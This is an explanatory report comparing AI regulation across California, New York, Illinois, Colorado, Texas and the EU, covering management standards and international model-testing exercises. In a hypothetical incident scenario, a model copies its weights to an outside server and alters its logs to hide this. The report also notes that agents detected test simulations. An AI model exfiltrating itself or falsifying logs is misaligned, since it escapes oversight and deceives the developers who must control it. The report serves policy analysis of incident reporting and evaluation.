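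Later plans in the House would instead set a federal minimum and keep stronger state laws. Much of the dispute is over whether to do this. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that the Obernolte–Trahan bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. He also argued that states have acted to protect families while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk, but said that a national rule should protect at least as much as it pre-empts.

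Obernolte argued that a clear federal framework would promote innovation and protect Americans from new risks. Trahan's office added that the federal government can run transparency and audit rules better than the states can. That is plausible for frontier models, since judging them takes rare expertise and access to classified weapons information, and state emergency agencies mostly lack both. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, agreed that Congress should act. Before signing his state's bill, he said that Congress and the president have "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

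The three state statutes on frontier models are similar, because two of them copy most of the first. Capitol News Illinois (2026) describes such laws as "effectively creating a de facto national standard". Supporters of pre-emption often describe state laws as a patchwork that no company can follow, but this complaint applies better to laws on automated decisions. Colorado and Texas took quite different approaches to those, and thousands of ordinary businesses must work out which rules apply.

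The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard could follow, along with tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. A bill that only removes state laws now looks unlikely to pass. A stronger federal law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

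### Sorting the differences

Some of the differences are a matter of vocabulary. A company that California calls a frontier developer is usually, under EU law, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Colorado's "consequential decisions", Korea's "high-impact" AI and Europe's "high-risk" systems largely overlap, and a company can keep one inventory of its software with a column for each. But "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk" differ in substance. The European code of practice requires developers to assess the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation of people, and the three American laws have no equivalent.

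The laws also differ in how strict they are. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten. A developer that meets New York's requirements on both points will also satisfy California's.

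Differences of scope are larger. Three imaginary developers show how the thresholds work:

| Developer | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Trains with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, revenue $2 billion | All the systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| Trains with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, revenue $100 million | All the systemic-risk duties | Model reports and incident reports, but no framework |
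| Trains with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, revenue $2 billion | All the systemic-risk duties | All the duties |

The first developer could follow the American rules voluntarily, but no state could enforce them. The second developer's American duties are weaker than they look, because all three states penalize only large developers for failing to report an incident.

The American laws differ most in how much proof of compliance they require. Illinois will require an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer has followed the law. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. A developer could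 send its Illinois audit report to California, but SB 53 gives the report no legal effect there.

Colorado's law makes compliance easier to prove by accepting some notices and procedures that organizations already use under federal law. Federal credit law already requires a bank that refuses a loan to send the customer a notice. If that notice also contains what Colorado requires, the bank need not send a second one. Schools can likewise use their existing procedures under federal student records law.

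### Does any pair of laws truly contradict?

Most of these duties add to one another without conflicting. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants to employers in Denver and Dublin. From January 2027 it must give the Denver employer documentation, and the employer must notify applicants and explain rejections. From December 2027 the company must also manage the system's risks, test its data and assess its conformity under the EU's AI Act. European law will also entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation of the AI's role, so one well-written letter could serve both employers. The company has more work than if it sold in one place, but neither law forbids what the other requires.

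The drafters also prevented some conflicts. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. California and New York let developers redact their published documents to protect national security or to comply with another law. Colorado does not require any disclosure that federal law prohibits.

The best-known claimed contradiction concerns discrimination. The December 2025 order argued that Colorado's 2024 act might force AI models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. An April 2025 order had told federal agencies to stop enforcing, as far as possible, rules against unintentional discrimination. If one government requires companies to prevent unequal outcomes and another regards such efforts as distortion or even discrimination, a company seems to have no lawful option.

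Whether an employer faces a conflict between laws depends on how it complies. Suppose a hiring tool in Denver recommends 30% of the men who apply and 15% of the women. The employer could add points to every woman's score, but a 1991 federal statute forbids employers from adjusting test scores by sex or race. Or it might find that the tool marks applicants down for employment gaps, which do little to predict performance in this job. Removing that criterion would narrow the difference in recommendation rates without treating any applicant differently because of sex or making the tool less accurate.

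The case is harder if the criterion does predict performance, because the employer would then have to give up some accuracy or keep the gap. Even so, the 2024 act required reasonable care, not equal results, so an employer that had looked for alternatives and documented its reasons had a defence. The April 2025 order does not settle the matter either, since it governs what federal agencies enforce, and an employer does not break it by testing its software for unequal outcomes.

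The Justice Department instead argued in court that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity. If that is right, Colorado could not impose the duty, however easily companies could meet it, and only a court or the legislature could resolve the question. The legislature did so by dropping the duty. The 2026 law only divides fault between developers and users in lawsuits under existing discrimination law.

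The EU AI Act still requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and reduce it, and Texas's act does not. A company can run the European checks in Texas too, since Texas does not forbid them. Checking for bias against an ethnic or religious group often requires data on ethnicity or religion, which the GDPR restricts, so the EU's own laws conflicted. The AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose, and the July 2026 amendment widened that permission.

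Chinese and EU law offer a stronger candidate for a real contradiction. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without government approval. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from any provider that sells a general-purpose model in Europe. If the office asked a developer in Hangzhou for test records stored there and the Chinese government refused approval, the developer would have to break one of the two laws, assuming that China counts the office as a law enforcement body. The developer could avoid this by keeping a copy of its European records in Europe from the start, but it may need approval to export those too.

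### One incident, four sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue sells a frontier model in the United States and Europe. Its staff, some of them in New York, also use the model to write software. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 February 2027, engineers discover that the model copied its weights to a rented server outside the company and altered its activity logs to hide this. They shut the server down. Nobody has been hurt, and the engineers see no immediate danger to life.

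| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it count? | Yes, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Same test | Same test | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights |
| Whom to tell | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
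| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to believe so reasonably | Learning enough to believe so reasonably | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days: 18 February | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on 6 February | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on 6 February | 5 days: 8 February |

If the engineers had seen an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states would also have required the company to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The European code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

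All of these laws cover the incident, but for different reasons, and small changes to the facts would make them diverge. If human thieves had copied the weights and nobody had been hurt, the three states would not have required a report, because their definitions cover stolen weights only when the theft results in death or injury. The European code would still have given the company five days to report, though this is arguable, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident depends on harm. If the model had falsified its logs but copied nothing, the company would probably have had to report to the three states but not to Brussels. If a chatbot had contributed to one user's death, the European deadline would have been ten days, and the American definitions would usually not have applied, since they require a loss of control or harm on a far larger scale.

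A common report form would remove some of this work. California and New York ask for the same four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Illinois asks developers for the first three and will build the fourth into its reporting system. The European code calls for more, including the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and an analysis of the cause. A form with every field would satisfy all four jurisdictions. The company could send it everywhere by 6 February with the European analysis unfinished and add the rest later, since all three states accept amended reports.

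With a shared form, a company would still have to decide whether an incident qualifies and give separate reasons under the American and European definitions. It would also still have to report to each state, because no state treats a report to another state as a report to itself. The strictest deadline would in effect apply everywhere, so California would receive a hurried account on the third day instead of a considered one on the fifteenth. A shared form also creates a legal risk for the company. If it tells California that it discovered the incident on Wednesday morning, New York and Illinois can use that statement to show that a report on Sunday was late.

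Confidentiality would remain a separate problem. Each state exempts incident reports from its own public records law. New York's office may share a report with other governments, and the act keeps the shared copy secret under New York law, but the act cannot control whether another government's records law requires the receiving agency to release it.

The state laws have provisions for accepting compliance with federal rules in place of their own. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rules then satisfies the state's reporting duty by following them, and breaks state law if it doesn't. A state could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on the companies that choose it. New York still requires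 a copy of each report. Illinois, in a section headed "Interoperability", offers to accept federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if they also require equivalent independent audits. All three provisions cover only federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not count in any of these states, even if it contained everything they ask for.

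## What do existing AI standards count for under each law?

Companies often organise their AI work around one of three documents: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the European standard EN 18286. All three concern how an organisation manages AI, and none sets how accurate or safe a particular system must be. Following one of them can bring legal protection in some jurisdictions but not others.

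### What each document requires

NIST published its framework in January 2023, after collecting about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. It is free and voluntary, and it has no certification scheme. It groups 72 recommended outcomes under four functions:

- Govern covers policies and responsibilities.
- Map covers a system's purpose, setting and possible effects.
- Measure covers testing.
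- Manage covers what to do about the risks, including whether to release the system at all.

In 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and similar content.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard, like ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy and objectives, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The organisation picks the controls its risk assessment calls for and justifies leaving out the others. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation.

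CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 to support Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to run a quality management system with 13 elements, from design checks to incident reporting. The standard applies to every sector, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act, a meaning that surprises people new to regulatory standards.

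### One requirement in three versions

All three documents include risk management, so a table comparing them would show a match. Suppose a company in Melbourne sells software that scores university applications. Its engineers discover that it marks down essays by people who learned English late, even when tutors rate those essays as highly as others.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company considers the consequences for itself, the applicants and society, estimates how likely they are, and compares the result with its own criteria. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, and the company looks for anything that could help or hinder its own AI objectives. If fairness to applicants is one of those objectives, the bias will rank high. If the bias is acceptable under the company's criteria, managers can formally accept the remaining risk, and an auditor who finds the process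 in order can still certify the company.

NIST's framework defines risk by the likelihood of an event and the size of its consequences. A company that follows it would measure and document the difference in scores. But the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so the company could still release the software.

Software that helps decide university admissions is high-risk under the AI Act. Article 9 requires the provider to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which under EU law include freedom from discrimination based on language. The provider must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, and test the system against measures it set in advance. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but a regulator can disagree and take the software off the market.

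| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | Article 9 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | Effects of uncertainty, good or bad | Likelihood and size of consequences, good or bad | Probability and severity of harm |
| Whose interests | The organisation, individuals and society | People, organisations and the environment | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Choice of measures | The organisation's, with reasons | The organisation's | Design first, then safeguards, then information for users |
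| Who decides what is acceptable | The organisation | The organisation | The provider, subject to regulators and courts |

The company could satisfy all three with one process that applies the European test first and then considers the company's own business risks. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not show a European regulator that the company had done this, because a company can earn the same certificate with looser criteria.

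### Why the EU did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for covering Article 17 of the AI Act. It found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act treat risk, and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation responsibly pursue objectives it chooses itself, whereas the Act regulates products that can hurt people who never dealt with the company that made them.

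The freedom to choose controls was another obstacle. Leon Smith notes that a harmonised standard must not leave such choices to the provider. The Commission's checklist for assessing standards also requires reproducible tests and text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. If each company could pick its own controls, the presumption of conformity would protect companies that had done quite different things.

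Because of the decision, a company already certified to the international standard must do more work for Europe, and other countries can't rely on Europe to promote the ISO text. If anyone challenged the decision over AI built into goods, the Commission's reasons would fit the exception in world trade rules for inappropriate standards.

To limit the extra work, the European drafters included notes in the draft of EN 18286 for organisations that already use ISO/IEC 42001, and annexes that map the draft's structure to that standard and to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. The Melbourne company could reuse much of its existing work, such as training records, document control and internal audits, but would have to rewrite the parts that depend on its own choice of objectives.

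### What EN 18286 covers

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Companies could rely on it for a presumption of conformity under the Act only once the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, through an implementing decision that Digital Policy Alert records. It was the first standard to gain this status.

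The presumption of conformity under EN 18286 covers only Article 17(1), which lists the 13 elements of the quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1). That sentence requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before selling a system and to keep it up to date. The presumption does not cover the rest of Article 11(1) or the annex, which set out what the documentation must show. The standard's legal effect is therefore much narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it says the standard "changes everything".

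The 13 elements include the risk management system that Article 9 requires. If the Melbourne company follows EN 18286, a regulator must presume that risk management is properly included in its quality system. The regulator need not presume that the company has managed the risks well, because the presumption does not cover Article 9. The company could have faultless procedures and still sell software that breaks the Act by discriminating against some applicants.

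The presumption covers one sentence of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself, but the standard is more useful in practice than that suggests. Most providers of high-risk AI assess their own compliance, and as part of that they must verify that their quality system meets Article 17. For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a notified body checks this. Providers and notified bodies can now use the same text, which should make their conclusions easier to compare.

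### The missing standards and the postponement

The other standards in the set were still in preparation when the Commission cited EN 18286. The European drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN" until the standards bodies approve them, cover:

- risk management, for Article 9 (prEN 18228);
- the quality and governance of data sets, and the handling of bias, for Article 10 (prEN 18284 and prEN 18283);
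- logging, transparency and human oversight, for Articles 12 to 14 (the first part of prEN 18229, with a separate ISO/IEC text on logging);
- accuracy and robustness, for Article 15 (the second part of prEN 18229);
- cybersecurity, also for Article 15 (prEN 18282);
- conformity assessment, for Article 43 (prEN 18285).

The Slovenian edition of the draft cybersecurity standard listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) is dated July 2026, a month before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

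The Commission's 2023 request asked for the standards by April 2025. When its officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Even EN 18286, the quickest of the set, started late. Leon Smith reports that the standards bodies approved the project in October 2024 and sent the draft out for public comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

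In February 2026 the European Commission said it was concerned about the delay. It was not planning to write common specifications, the substitute rules that the Act lets it adopt, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps.

Parliament and the member states' governments changed the deadlines instead. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and member states were late in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems, originally due to comply from August 2026, and by a year for AI in regulated products. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the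 old deadlines.

The EU could legally have kept the old dates, because companies may prove compliance without a harmonised standard. But thousands of companies would then have had to interpret phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" by themselves. Providers of the biometric systems mentioned above would also have lost the option of assessing themselves, because Article 43 allows this only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they must pay a notified body to do the assessment.

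The delay harms the people whom the software judges, since a student scored unfairly by the Melbourne company's software in 2026 has to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. It also created an awkward incentive, because some of the companies that help write the standards gained time when the standards were late. The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the duties to the standards' readiness, with the new dates as the latest possible. The final regulation fixes the dates, so another late standard will not move them unless legislators act again.

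### Who writes the European standards?

EN 18286 now has legal effect, which strengthens the demand to know who wrote it. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint prompted the European Ombudsman's inquiry, wanted the Commission to impose rules like those for its own expert groups. It asked for the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes, working documents, and declarations from consultants about the clients they represent.

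The standards bodies' rules, by contrast, limit disclosure. Their working documents should not leave the organisations that cooperate in the drafting. When participants use what they heard in a meeting, the code of conduct bars them from revealing who said it or that person's employer, unless it is in the official minutes or the person consents.

CEN and CENELEC defended the process in a response that the European Commission attached to its own reply. They pointed out that every finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone interested can comment through the national standards bodies. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, an online group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. The enquiry lets outsiders object to a draft, but it does not show them who proposed a clause or which alternatives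 the committee rejected.

The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 court ruling that opened harmonised standards to the public does not apply to drafts and minutes. It also argued that releasing those documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Finally, it objected that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups would exclude companies that sell AI, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

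The complaint that large companies dominate the committee is harder to judge. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted to know about, and a count of members does not show who writes the text. Other evidence supports the Commission. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for quality management and risk management, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this, but its grants to ANEC, which average €1.37 million a year, have to cover the body's work on all kinds of standards.

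In a 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the 2024 ruling left a gap in the law by taking no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could require more openness from the standards bodies.

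In November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. She accepted that it had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged it to use its existing means to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of non-binding suggestions. The Commission's proposed standardisation law provides for a list of participants, which would meet one of the complainant's demands if Parliament and the governments agree to it.

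NIST's framework has attracted less criticism of this kind. NIST published its drafts for comment, and anyone can read the final text for free. Less was also at stake, because releasing the text did not change any company's legal rights.

### What a crosswalk shows

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one document to the parts of another. A crosswalk for NIST's framework lists each recommended outcome with the corresponding clauses of a document such as ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has done the work for one document can use the table to find which records it can reuse for the other and what is missing.

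NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists the published tables and explains how new ones are added. Outside organisations write most of them. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001, and INCITS, an American standards body, supplied those for ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems. Public bodies in Singapore, South Korea and Japan contributed tables for their own national guidance. NIST staff check that each submission describes NIST's framework accurately, maps it to a resource that is free online and contains no advertising. The list nonetheless includes tables for several ISO standards, which ISO sells.

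NIST's conditions do not address whether the table describes the other document accurately, and NIST warns that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other. A reader who wants to rely on Microsoft's table must therefore buy ISO/IEC 42001 and check the table against it.

Such a table can hide differences between requirements, as the risk management example shows. One NIST outcome is that an organisation decides and documents how much risk it will tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to set criteria for acceptable risk. These belong in the same row, and a company could use one document for both. Article 9 of the AI Act also refers to acceptable risk, so a table might put it in that row too. The company's document would then appear to satisfy European law, although the Act limits what risk the company may accept.

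The list has no crosswalk to the final AI Act. Its only European entry is an illustration from January 2023 that relates NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the proposed Act and three other policy documents. Lawmakers changed the proposal considerably before adopting it in 2024.

The annexes of EN 18286 that map it to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001 help companies reuse their work, and a mistake in them would cause inconvenience. Another annex, which matches its clauses to the EU AI Act, affects companies' rights because the Commission has examined the match and a regulator must accept it. A crosswalk by Microsoft or by NIST itself has no such authority.

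### American states that name a framework

Colorado's 2024 act gave the NIST and ISO documents two roles. According to LexBlog, NIST's framework helped define a reasonable risk management policy and helped companies establish a defence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required businesses that used high-risk AI to have such a policy, and let them measure it against NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act.

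The defence applied when the state's attorney general sued. A company had to discover and fix the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with a suitable framework. In the wording that IRMI reproduces, the first option joins the two documents with "and", so a company that followed only one of them might have had to argue that it qualified under another option, such as an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general designated.

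Neither provision survived. Colorado's 2026 replacement law does not mention NIST, ISO or any risk management framework, mainly because the legislature dropped the duties that the frameworks had helped to define, including the requirement that businesses run a risk management programme. The attorney general can write rules to clarify the new law, but no longer has an express power to designate frameworks.

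The legislature still lets compliance with one set of rules count as compliance with another. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms and customer data count as complying with the new law in their insurance business. The provisions for banks and schools work similarly. All of these provisions refer to other laws that public authorities enforce, rather than to standards.

Suppose the Melbourne company also sells its software to a university in Boulder. From January 2027, it would have to give the university documentation that mentions the problem with essays by late learners of English. It would also have to keep records of its compliance for at least three years. Its ISO/IEC 42001 files would supply much of this material, but the certificate would have no effect under the law.

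Texas has a defence like Colorado's old one. Under its 2025 act, a company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 probably qualifies. A company that acts in good faith will seldom need this defence, because the act mostly prohibits intentional misuse.

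Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to write a risk management policy that considers the guidance in NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. A plan written to meet federal requirements also satisfies this requirement. In 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill that went further. It would have presumed that companies following the NIST or ISO documents met the related requirements, much as European law does for companies following harmonised standards.

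| Law | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No presumption | No presumption | Presumption for Article 17(1) and one sentence of Article 11(1) |
| Colorado, 2024 act (never enforced) | Yardstick for the risk policy and part of a defence | Same | Only if equivalent |
| Colorado, 2026 law | No stated effect | No stated effect | No stated effect |
| Texas | Probably supports the internal review defence | Generative AI Profile supports it | Uncertain, because it covers more than risk |
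| Montana, critical infrastructure | Named as guidance | Named as guidance | Possibly another recognised framework |

Texas and Montana both refer to the latest version of NIST's framework, so a federal agency can change what counts under state law. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. A company relying on the revised framework would have a valid defence in Texas even if it had stopped checking for some of the harms that the European Act requires it to look for.

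## Could one safety standard for the most capable AI models serve every jurisdiction?

The NIST, ISO and European documents deal with how an organisation manages AI of any kind. Laws on frontier models concern whether a particular model could help cause a disaster and what its developer has done to prevent one. No published standard covers those questions for every government with such laws, so developers rely on a mixture of company policies, codes and shared tests.

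### What exists in place of a standard

Many developers write their own safety frameworks. A framework typically names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It also explains how the company tests for these abilities and which protections it adds when a model comes close to having them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists frameworks from Amazon, Google DeepMind, South Korea's NAVER Cloud and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each company chooses its own thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls "critical capability levels" and Amazon calls "critical capability thresholds", so a model could reach one company's threshold but not the other's.

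The EU has gone furthest towards a common text. The safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a framework and assess each model for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must report the results to the AI Office and hold the model back if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. The chapter leaves much open to interpretation. For example, one commitment requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance about how it handles them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret that commitment and includes a checklist for companies.

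The G7 countries adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about their safety work, and the OECD publishes the answers without certifying them.

In China, a government standards committee published an AI safety governance framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published another in July 2025 for frontier models. The second framework sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Like the EU code, and unlike the American state laws, it covers large-scale manipulation.

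| | Who sets the danger thresholds | Who checks | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | Each developer | Mostly the developer | Large developers must follow their own framework in California, and soon in New York and Illinois |
| EU code, safety chapter | Each developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The AI Office, and outside evaluators for many models | One way to show compliance with the AI Act |
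| G7 reporting framework | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Shanghai framework | Its authors propose them | The developer that adopts it | None |

### What happened when governments ran the same tests

A common standard would need tests that give similar results whoever runs them. Nine countries and the EU have worked on this since November 2024 through a network of national AI institutes that does not include China. In late 2025 they renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

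In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after checking the code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
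| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from differences in how each team's software extracted the model's answer and how much text it let the model write. The teams found this only by exchanging code and reading each other's logs. The gap in reading comprehension came from the instructions. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining their instructions, while the other two teams gave basic ones. All three reading scores were correct, but the American one measured what the model could do with help. If a law had set a limit of 80, the same model would have exceeded it in Washington but not in London or Singapore.

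A second exercise, in February 2025, compared results across languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine members took part and that the United States did not. One strand tested two models in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of private information. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then checked the judgements. One judge disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. When they disagreed with people, the judges were usually too lenient. For example, both classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

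The human graders also sometimes disagreed over whether an agent that sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name has acted unsafely. Some agents noticed that the test was a simulation, which makes their behaviour a poorer guide to what they would do in real use.

In the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran hacking exercises from a shared set-up, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, which is encouraging for comparing results. But raising the setting that controls randomness lowered one model's performance and not the other's. In one set of 79 tasks, there were 45 that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others, so a tester who ran each task once could easily have misjudged the model.

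Singapore and South Korea followed up with a smaller joint test of how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine tasks such as employee onboarding (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents (2026)*). The whole network agreed on its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers always to score answers the same way, but to adapt their instructions to each model to measure the best it can do. It also advises them to check a sample of automatic grades against human judgement. This advice would have explained the reading comprehension gap in advance.

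The guidance mainly covers automated capability tests that use existing question sets. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results, all of which frontier laws depend on heavily. The network intends to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

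The members also differ in how much of the testing they control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each institute's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada, a rich country, running a model in any exercise, although the records do not show whether either wanted to. A regulator that has never run a test will find it harder to judge another country's results. The AI judges were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, is not a member.

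### How the laws make room for a standard

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The New York and Illinois laws list the same subject. None of the three laws names a standard, and a developer could apparently comply with California's by explaining that it has adopted none.

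A large developer that writes a standard into its safety framework becomes legally bound to follow it, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company writes that it tests every model according to a particular ISO document, California could penalise it for skipping a test. The CBPR privacy requirements gain legal force in the United States in the same way, through a company's own promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation but notes that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, which is hard to do if they adopt an exact standard.

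An international standard could also gain effect if a federal rule cited it, because the three states may accept a federal rule as equivalent to some or all of their own. The effect in California would be small, since its clause covers only incident reports. In AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), the state must also withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. Separately, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", though the legislature would have to make any change. The department must consider the thresholds in international standards and align with a federal definition as far as that suits the law's purposes.

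European law gives the code of practice a more definite role, because a provider can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act until a harmonised standard exists. Following such a standard would then create a presumption of conformity. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), the code supports compliance with both Article 53, on all general-purpose models, and Article 55, on those with systemic risk. Companies can also prove compliance in other ways, and when the code opened for signature, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) describes the code as a bridge to formal standards. The European standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems, so they will not replace the code.

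### Copying the law instead

The American states aligned their rules without a standard by copying statutory text, and three governors signed the frontier laws within ten months. EN 18286, the first standard approved under the AI Act, took about twenty months from project start to approval.

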